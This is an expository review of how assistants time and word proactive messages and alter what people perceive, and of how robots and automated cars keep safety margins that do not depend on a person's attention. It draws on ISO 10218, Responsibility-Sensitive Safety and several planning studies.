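### Waiting for a better moment

An assistant can often make a message less disruptive by holding it until the person finishes their current task. Research cited in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity* found that developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on security or the structure of a program.

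*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) describes a five-day workplace test in which 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered to improve their code without being asked. It made 229 offers, about three per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers made at a natural break, such as just after saving a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task, such as just after declining an edit. Someone who has just declined an edit may be annoyed with the assistant as well as busy, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

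A two-week study of 18 people, cited in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), found that they accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. However, people may have rated a moment as more appropriate because they liked the suggestion. *When2Talk* (2026) sets out a fairer comparison for assistants that talk to car passengers. One version speaks as soon as something happens, and the other can speak immediately, wait or stay silent. When both speak, they use the same message.

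Smart glasses can detect signs that the wearer needs help. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested glasses that track a reader's gaze. Every half second, a language model recorded the word or object the reader was looking at. At the end of a passage, the model used these records to infer which parts the reader had found difficult, and a voice assistant offered to explain them. For comparison, another version of the assistant guessed the difficult parts from the text alone. The researchers analysed results from 36 people, who each used both versions with different passages.

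Participants answered 96.3% of the factual recall questions correctly after using the gaze-aware assistant, compared with 88.9% after using the other assistant (p = 0.019). Each passage had three of these questions, and the difference was eight correct answers out of 108. Scores for defining terms and for deeper understanding did not differ significantly. Participants also spoke less to the gaze-aware assistant, an average of 57 words instead of 83, which suggests that they had less to explain about what they needed.

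Some participants said the assistant had mistaken rereading for confusion. One had reread the parts they understood best, and another had skimmed a passage because they already knew the topic.

In early trials, the assistant interrupted people while they were reading, often at bad moments, and frustrated them even when it had correctly identified their difficulty. Danry and colleagues therefore moved all the help to the end of the passage, so their results support using gaze to choose what to explain, but not when to interrupt.

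*ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes glasses that time their help by estimating what the wearer is holding in working memory. The glasses weigh the value of a message against the disruption it would cause, much as Horvitz proposed. In a test with 12 people, they offered help more selectively than an assistant without the memory model, and people engaged with more of it. Both glasses studies used set tasks, so neither shows how people would respond to months of such help at home.

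To give reminders in daily life, an assistant needs a record of the past and a way to judge when to speak. For example, it might mention the sparkling water at home when the person reaches for another bottle in a shop. *MemoProAgent* (2026) reports that a language model succeeded 96% of the time in tests on video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, when it had the right memory at the right moment. Its success rate fell to 38% without the timing and 15% without the memory. These tests measured whether the reminders were correct, not whether a real person would have welcomed them.

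Simulated people can't settle when an assistant should interrupt. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) tried to reproduce, with simulated residents, a week-long study of when people at home are willing to talk to a smart speaker. The simulated residents were extremely willing to talk while asleep, and much less willing than real people while resting or doing chores.

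### Wording an urgent message

A driver about to hit another car needs a warning immediately, and a long message could arrive too late to help. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) divides the delay into the time the assistant takes to reach the words that tell the person what to do and the time the person then takes to react. The person may start to act while the assistant is still talking. The researchers also model how long the person keeps following the instruction.

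They measure time in spoken words, at about 0.3 seconds each, and assume that a person reacts two words after understanding what to do. If the assistant says "Slow down, there is a car merging from the left", the driver understands the instruction after two words and starts to slow after about 1.2 seconds. If it says "There is a car merging from the left, so slow down", the driver understands the instruction after eleven words and starts to slow after about 3.9 seconds. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 75 metres in the extra 2.7 seconds.

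A warning that says only "Slow down!" is quick, but the driver may not know the reason for it and brake too hard. Giving the reason right after the instruction partly avoids this problem, although the driver still has to obey before hearing the reason.

Hsu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train an assistant to choose when to speak, what about and at what length. The assistant then picks a suitable sentence from a prepared list. A language model wrote the sentences and estimated how much a listener would understand after each word. The table shows how often simulated people successfully landed a spacecraft or drove past merging traffic with each of three versions of the assistant.

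| Delays the assistant allowed for | Landing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 28% |
| Time to say the message | 94% | 87% |
| Time to say the message and to react | 97% | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing for the time it takes to speak. The benefit of longer messages was less clear. Full sentences did no better than brief commands in the landing game, and in driving they raised success from 93% to 97%, a difference within the variation between runs. The researchers had also programmed the simulated drivers to follow longer instructions for more time.

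The assistant worked only with simulated people who reacted quickly. In the landing game, its success rate fell to zero when the simulated pilot's reaction time rose from two words to three, or about 0.9 seconds. Even an assistant trained for that delay succeeded only 11% of the time. Attentive drivers can easily take 0.9 seconds to respond to a car braking ahead, so the method might fail with ordinary people. The researchers have not tested it with real people, and they acknowledge that its assumptions about understanding and reaction times need such tests.

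### Finding what the person does not know

The planners that told a returning cook about the salt were correcting an outdated belief. A person may also misunderstand how a task works, and will then repeat the mistake until someone explains it. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novice cook who microwaves a raw egg. Telling the cook to use a pot prevents that one mistake, but if the assistant explains that pressure builds up in sealed containers, the cook will also know to pierce a potato before microwaving it.

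The SENSEI system starts with an expert's knowledge of the task, written as separate blocks that describe the objects and what each action requires and does. It compares the steps a person took with the steps an expert would take. One neural network predicts which blocks the person has wrong, and another predicts what the person believes instead. SENSEI can then limit its explanation to those points. The researchers trained it on simulated people with one misconception each, but it could still identify two or three at once.

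Researchers tested SENSEI on 20 people in a cooking game. Each person lacked two pieces of information, such as how to open a locked door. After a first attempt, they read SENSEI's advice and tried again. The advice corrected 89.5% of the gaps in their knowledge, and the overlap between their steps and an expert's rose from 0.74 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. No one made a second attempt without the advice, so some of the improvement in their steps may have come from practice.

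Only 55.5% of the corrections were both necessary and successful. People reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 that told them something they already knew, yet they rated the system 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness. If a useful tip adds 20 points of value and a needless one subtracts 2, the tips add 38 points and subtract about 3. People read them between attempts, when a needless tip wastes only a few seconds. In traffic, where reading one could cause a crash, the same tips might do more harm than good.

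SENSEI models people as planning sensibly with the knowledge they have, so it could mistake a lapse of attention for ignorance. Someone who knows how to open the door but walks past it while distracted needs to be reminded of it rather than taught how to open it. Hiranaka and colleagues also warn that the system may treat a good approach as an error because it differs from the expert's.

### Changing what the person sees

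An assistant can also help without giving a message. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, proposed changing what a person sees to compensate for errors in how they interpret it. If a pilot tends to underestimate how far a spacecraft is tilting, the assistant can exaggerate the tilt on the display.

The assistant calculates its own belief about the situation, $b$, and predicts what the person would believe after seeing a display $o$, written $\hat{b}_H(o)$. It then shows the display that minimises

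$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(b \,\|\, \hat{b}_H(o)\big)$$

which measures how far the person's predicted belief is from the assistant's. The assistant learns how people misread the display from the mistakes they make on tasks whose goals it knows. After that it doesn't need to know what the person is trying to do, because it tries only to give them an accurate belief.

The researchers tested this on 12 people in four tasks. In a driving game with delayed video, the assistant replaced each delayed frame with a prediction of the current one, and people drove much better (p < 0.001). In a navigation task, it learned which landmarks people didn't know and referred to other landmarks instead, so they reached their goal sooner. It helped less with recognising handwritten digits shown one row of pixels at a time. Accuracy was 74.2% when the assistant chose the rows and 71.7% when they appeared at random.

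In the spacecraft game, people kept the craft more level when the assistant exaggerated the tilt indicator (p < 0.05). Everyone played without help first, so practice may have contributed to this result, although Reddy and colleagues point out that performance improved sharply when the assistance began.

The method saves people the time it takes to read or listen, but it makes them depend on what the assistant shows them. The driving game's predicted video was based on earlier images and the player's steering, so it could not show anything that appeared during the delay. That hardly matters on an empty track with quarter-second delays, but on a real road the video could leave out a pedestrian.

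### Guiding a driver's eyes to a hazard

An assistant can add cues that show a person where to look without otherwise changing the scene. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes this for when an automated car can't identify an object and asks the driver to take over. A camera would find where the driver was looking, and software would pick out other parts of the scene that affected what the driver should do. A head-up display would then project a series of markers leading from the driver's gaze, past those places, to the hazard. Sounds would become more insistent as the danger grew.

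The extra stops address *target fixation*, in which a person under pressure stares at one hazard and may miss a second or even steer towards the first. But a driver who spent half a second looking at each of two markers before looking at the hazard would travel another 36 metres at 130 km/h. Shleibik and colleagues have not built a prototype or tested the idea on people, so it is unclear whether drivers would follow the markers or whether doing so would help.

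Markers could also cause the problem they are meant to solve, because a driver following them is not searching the rest of the road. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) compared augmented reality, which adds graphics to a person's view, with a phone map for people working with a robot. Those using augmented reality looked at their surroundings more and kept better track of the robot. However, much of the attention they no longer gave to the map went to the graphics instead of the physical surroundings. A test that covers only the highlighted object would miss this shift in attention.

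Designers can include it in the value of a warning. Suppose a cue makes one driver in 20 miss another hazard, and missing it costs 100. Each cue then has an extra expected cost of 5, and the assistant should give it only if

$$20p - 2(1-p) - 5 > 0$$

The threshold rises from 9% to about 32%. To measure the added harm, researchers would have to include uncued hazards in their experiments and record how often people missed them with and without the guidance.

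An assistant that controls what people notice can also steer what they do. Someone choosing a route will probably avoid a road if the assistant mentions its hazards but not the alternative's. Reddy and colleagues' method offers some protection because it is designed to give the person accurate beliefs and leave the decision to them. But it can do so by showing a false reading, which they describe as a way to "trick" the person into the right estimate.

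A false reading is risky even when it is meant to help. The assistant adjusted the tilt indicator to each player, so a co-pilot reading the same display would see an angle distorted for someone else. A pilot who didn't know about the exaggeration would also have no reason to doubt the reading if the assistant was wrong. It would be safer to keep the true angle visible and label the adjusted one. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) similarly recommends that people wearing smart glasses that adapt to them be able to check which cue changed the assistant's behaviour and switch off that source.

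## Safety measures that do not rely on a person's attention

An assistant that overestimates what someone has noticed may leave out a useful warning, but a robot arm or car that makes the same mistake may move too close or too fast and injure them. One response is to design machines to be safe even around people who haven't noticed them. On this view, a machine can use attention estimates to be more pleasant and efficient to share a space with, but never to reduce its safety margin.

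The evidence on attention strongly supports using safety measures that do not rely on it. Even trained models' estimates of what a person has noticed are often wrong, and a correct estimate is outdated as soon as the person looks back at a phone. People may also see a hazard and still not act. Some Volvo employees, for example, hit an obstacle while looking at it.

Physical margins are easier to check than measures that rely on attention, because an inspector can measure a robot's stopping distance but nobody can directly measure what a passer-by has noticed. A wide enough margin also protects people whose attention a camera may misread, such as a blind person who is facing the robot.

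### Keeping a robot arm at a distance

Many industrial robots already have safety measures that do not rely on a person's attention. The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2011 edition listed four ways for people and robots to work together but did not detail how to implement them. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, added those details in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took in much of its content. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including whether an otherwise gentle arm is holding a knife.

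One of the four methods is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch it. The robot must maintain a *protective separation distance*, the shortest distance allowed between its dangerous moving parts and any person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists the parts of the calculation:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

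Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while stopping. $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

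Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. In those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres during the reaction time and 0.2 metres while braking. Together they cover 1.1 metres, not counting the allowances for reach and sensing errors.

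Unlike a visibility-based planner, this formula ignores which way the person is facing. It assumes they keep walking straight at the robot until it stops. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a system that doesn't measure the person's speed uses 1.6 m/s, so the calculation may not protect someone who is running.

The same survey calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before the allowances, for a UR10e robot arm with a top speed of 5 m/s. But it assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 metres. An arm that braked evenly from 5 m/s would travel 0.25 metres in that time, which would raise the calculated distance to about 0.44 metres. Engineers have to use stopping figures that match the robot's actual speed.

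Slowing down reduces the distance. If the robot in the first example moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, the total falls from 1.1 metres to 0.58. Factories often apply this by dividing the floor into three areas, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes. The robot runs at full speed when the person is in the outer area, slows when they enter the middle one and stops when they enter the inner one. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a version in which a laser scanner tracks the person and the robot slows steadily as the person crosses the middle area.

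Another of the four methods, *power and force limiting*, allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to cause injury. Designers can round the robot's edges, cover it with soft material and limit its force. The 2025 edition requires them to measure the forces and pressures of a collision. This method protects people who have not noticed the robot, even if it touches them.

The standard does not cover the delivery robot in the hospital corridor. Its first part excludes healthcare robots and service robots that interact with the public, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Its second part does not apply where the public has access, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025). Designers of public robots can use the calculation, but they will have to apply it to crowds, children and untrained people.

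### Safe following distances for cars

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a similar approach for automated vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their rule for following another car is to leave enough room to stop even if the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is

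$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b_1} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_2}\right)$$

where $v_1$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_2$ the speed of the car ahead. The response time is $\rho$, and $a$ is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at $b_1$ or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than $b_2$.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, with $a$ at 2 m/s², $b_1$ at 5 and $b_2$ at 8. An automated car with a response time of 0.5 seconds needs a gap of 29 metres. A human driver with an assumed response time of one second needs 44 metres.

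If that driver is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to respond, 44 metres is not enough. The car travels 50 metres before it starts to brake and hits the stationary car ahead at about 52 km/h. The formula allows for the driver speeding up before braking, so a driver who holds a steady speed can take up to about 1.5 seconds to respond and still avoid a collision.

RSS therefore protects an automated car's passengers from the car's own slow reactions, but not from an inattentive driver behind. It makes that driver responsible for the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that also requiring the car in front to speed up when another car approaches quickly from behind could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead of it. A separate rule requires cars to avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

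The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking limits. If the car ahead could stop instantly, the automated car in the example would need a gap of 54 metres instead of 29. Such large gaps would disrupt traffic, so the researchers want regulators to set reasonable values. They also accept that no car can be completely safe, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the others from hitting it.

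*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prevents collisions along the direction of travel. It also provides computer code that preserves the proof. The proof holds only if its assumptions about response times and braking do, so it can't rule out a crash with a driver who is on the phone and responds more slowly than assumed.

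### Robots that stop too often

Worst-case margins can make a robot very slow. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers in a 15,000-second simulation in which the same robot arm picked up and placed objects while a recorded person moved nearby. The standard controller assumed the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s. The other two used measured movements to predict how close the person would come while the robot was stopping.

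| Controller | Laps completed | Average speed, compared with normal | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard separation monitoring | 41 | 15% | 100% |
| Predictive, with limited swerving | 789 | 81% | 93% |
| Predictive, with free swerving | 994 | Not measured | 63% |

The standard controller took about six minutes per lap, and the predictive one with limited swerving took 19 seconds. This comparison probably exaggerates how much time separation monitoring usually adds. The average speeds differ by a factor of about five, which cannot explain a 19-fold difference in lap time.

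The predictive controller also had trouble when the person moved quickly. In a test with a real arm, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm couldn't reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the minimum distance to allow for this, which would reduce some of the extra speed.

Better scheduling can reduce stops without reducing the safety margin. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) points out that a planner ignoring the safety rules will send people and robots to the same place, which triggers more stops. If the planner sends the robot to the other end of the bench instead, both can keep working.

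Keeping enough clearance is harder in a crowd. If people are scattered at random with an average density of $D$ per square metre, the chance that nobody is within a distance $r$ of the robot is $e^{-D\pi r^2}$. A robot that needs 1.1 metres of clearance would have it 47% of the time at 0.2 people per square metre and 12% at 0.55. Slowing to 0.5 m/s would reduce the clearance it needs to 0.58 metres, which it would have 56% of the time even in the denser crowd.

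Robots can also stop because they predict that people will block every path, which researchers call the *freezing robot problem*. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites research in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. Another study found that robots did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55, so measuring only complete freezing would miss much of the decline in performance.

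*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot needs a model of how people and robots make room for each other, as well as predictions of each person's path. People walking through a crowd rely on others to shift slightly, and a robot that doesn't expect this may find no way through, even with more accurate predictions. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method that steers robots away from places where they are likely to get stuck, but it is designed for moderately dense crowds. In denser crowds, freezing is hard to avoid without people's cooperation.

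A robot that gives up its safety margin to keep moving risks collisions. In a simulated factory described in *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot among ten pedestrians stayed about a metre from them and had no collisions. As the crowd grew, it could no longer find a path outside people's personal space, so it passed closer to them. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

### When people behave unexpectedly

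A robot can avoid planning for the worst case all the time by becoming more cautious when its predictions start to fail. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed an early method of this kind. Their robot expects a person to take an efficient route to a known destination. It gives each possible movement $u$ from position $x$ the probability

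$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

$Q$ is higher for movements that make the route shorter, and $\beta$ is the robot's confidence in its model. The robot predicts that the person will take the most direct route when $\beta$ is high, and treats every movement as equally likely when $\beta$ is zero.

For example, a person can walk straight on or veer left or right, and veering either way lowers $Q$ by 1. With $\beta = 3$, the chance of veering left is about 5%, and with $\beta = 0.3$ it is about 30%. The robot initially assigns an 80% probability to $\beta = 3$. If the person veers left, a Bayesian update lowers this to 38%. The predicted chance of veering left or right at the next step rises from 19% to 41%, so the robot has to leave more room on both sides.

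The method does not require the robot to identify why the person veered. In the researchers' example, a person walks around a coffee spill that the robot can't detect. A robot with fixed confidence in its predictions keeps predicting a straight path and gets dangerously close, while one that updates its confidence moves further away. The researchers demonstrated the method with a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone accepted only plans with a predicted collision probability of 1% or less.

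This method suits distracted people because it assumes that nobody will move out of the robot's way. A walker who is reading a phone and going straight is easy to predict, so the robot can go round them without estimating what they have seen. But the robot becomes cautious only after something unexpected has happened, so it may not have time to react if a person suddenly steps sideways when it is already close. The safety guarantee is also only as good as the model behind it, as Fisac and colleagues acknowledge.

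These predictions take a lot of computing because the robot has to consider many positions and several values of $\beta$ at once. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a later version that uses specialised hardware to speed up the calculations.

### Planning for careless co-workers

In a factory, a robot may work with the same people all day, so it can learn who tends to ignore safety alarms. In *Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Careless Humans*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2024) use what the robot learns to give careless people fewer chances to put themselves in danger.

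They simulated a packaging line in which a robot put boxes on separate tables for four workers. If a worker's box was not ready, an alarm warned them to stay outside a marked area until the robot had delivered it. Careless workers ignored the alarm half the time and walked in, which interrupted the robot. The planner counts each worker's past violations, $V_i$, and gives the worker a priority of

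$$c_i = \frac{V_i}{\sum_j V_j}$$

If one worker has ignored three alarms, another has ignored one and the other two have ignored none, their priorities are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The robot tries to have boxes ready sooner for workers with higher priorities, so they have fewer alarms to ignore.

Over 2,000 simulated runs, this planner had about 73% fewer safety violations and about 10% higher efficiency than one that treated all the workers equally. A single careless worker reduced the equal-treatment planner's efficiency by about 12%, but the new planner's by less than 1%. In a second simulation, where two people assembled parts, the new planner had about 97% fewer violations.

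These are large improvements, but the simulated workers behaved as the planner's model assumed. Each had a fixed level of carelessness, and the robot always had full information about what everyone was doing. The planner also has to detect that people are breaking the rules before it can help them. Washington State University's *Robot planning tool accounts for human carelessness* describes tests with real robots and people as a future step.

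The priorities may also cause resentment. Once one worker has ignored an alarm, workers who have ignored none have a priority of zero, so their waiting time doesn't affect the planner's score. Workers could learn that ignoring alarms gets them faster service. Giving everyone a small minimum priority would reduce this problem.

The planner reduces how often people enter the dangerous area at the wrong time, but some entries still happen. A factory would still need separation monitoring or force limits for those cases.

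### The unequal cost of the two errors

A robot can wrongly classify an unaware person as aware, or an aware person as unaware. In the hospital corridor, the first error may cause a collision, because the robot relies on a walker who has not seen it to move aside. The second error usually delays the robot by a few seconds, because it takes an unnecessary detour.

Suppose an unnecessary detour costs three seconds. If the robot instead keeps to a narrow path and the person is unaware, there is a 1 in 50 chance of a collision, and the hospital considers a collision as bad as losing ten hours of the robot's work. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the expected cost of the narrow path with an unaware person is 720 seconds. If $p$ is the probability that the person is unaware, the narrow path is worthwhile only if

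$$720p < 3(1-p)$$

This requires $p$ to be below about 0.4%, so the awareness estimate would have to be above 99.6% and reliable at that level. No awareness model described so far is close to that reliable. A lower threshold could be enough for a robot with soft surfaces and low force, because a collision would do less harm.

The efficiency a robot loses by being cautious still matters because the loss occurs often. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) tested a real robot that learns from a person's movements whether they will help to avoid a collision. The robot's path was 62% less efficient, by the paper's measure, when the person would not help. A robot that assumed nobody would help would lose much of that efficiency even with people who would step aside.

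Extra caution towards one person should not put another at risk. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who has already seen it may surprise the driver behind, and models of human response times can help estimate that risk. A robot that stops in a doorway could block someone's way out in an emergency.

### Adding caution without removing it

Some mistakes about a person's awareness do more harm than others, which suggests that a machine should use an awareness estimate only to be more cautious than its standard safety margin requires. The standard margin has to protect someone who has not noticed the machine. If designers set it for attentive people and relied on the estimate to add room for distracted ones, a walker looking at a phone would be unprotected whenever the machine failed to detect the phone.

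For a car estimating how soon the driver behind will respond, the rule is

$$\rho = \max(\rho_{\text{standard}},\, \rho_{\text{estimated}})$$

If the standard response time is 1.5 seconds and the driver seems to be looking down, the car might assume three seconds and slow down earlier. If the driver seems alert, the car still assumes 1.5 seconds. Predictions of takeover time can follow the same rule.

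Tadano and colleagues' planner keeps the robot 0.3 metres from attentive pedestrians and 0.5 metres from distracted ones. It could do this without relying on a person's attention for safety. If the robot can always stop in time at 0.3 metres, that can be the standard margin, with the extra 0.2 metres added for comfort. If a distracted person needs 0.5 metres to be safe, the robot should give everyone at least that much.

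The rule allows a robot to reduce its margin when it has reliable measurements of a person's position and speed. In the factory example, the required distance would fall from 1.1 metres to 0.55 if the person approached at 0.5 m/s instead of 1.6. The system would still have to allow for the person speeding up before the robot stopped. It could test that allowance against recorded movements, without knowing what the person had noticed.

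The rule has a drawback, because most people a robot meets may be paying attention. *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2021) argues that a robot shouldn't take full responsibility for safety when people are willing to help. In the paper's simulation, an automated car flashes its headlights at a pedestrian who has not noticed it. The car continues if the pedestrian runs back to the pavement and stops if the pedestrian doesn't respond.

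Under the rule, the car would slow down in both cases and continue only once the pedestrian was out of its path. The car loses a few seconds when the pedestrian responds, but the rule also protects someone who sees the lights and then trips. The researchers fairly object that people who know a car will always stop may take advantage of it.

In heavy traffic, a car that waited for a gap so large that no other driver had to adjust might never change lanes, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this strict version of the rule as too cautious. The car has to rely on other drivers to some extent. Regulators can limit that reliance in advance by setting an assumed response time for other drivers that allows for ordinary lapses of attention, and that the car does not shorten when a driver seems to be watching.
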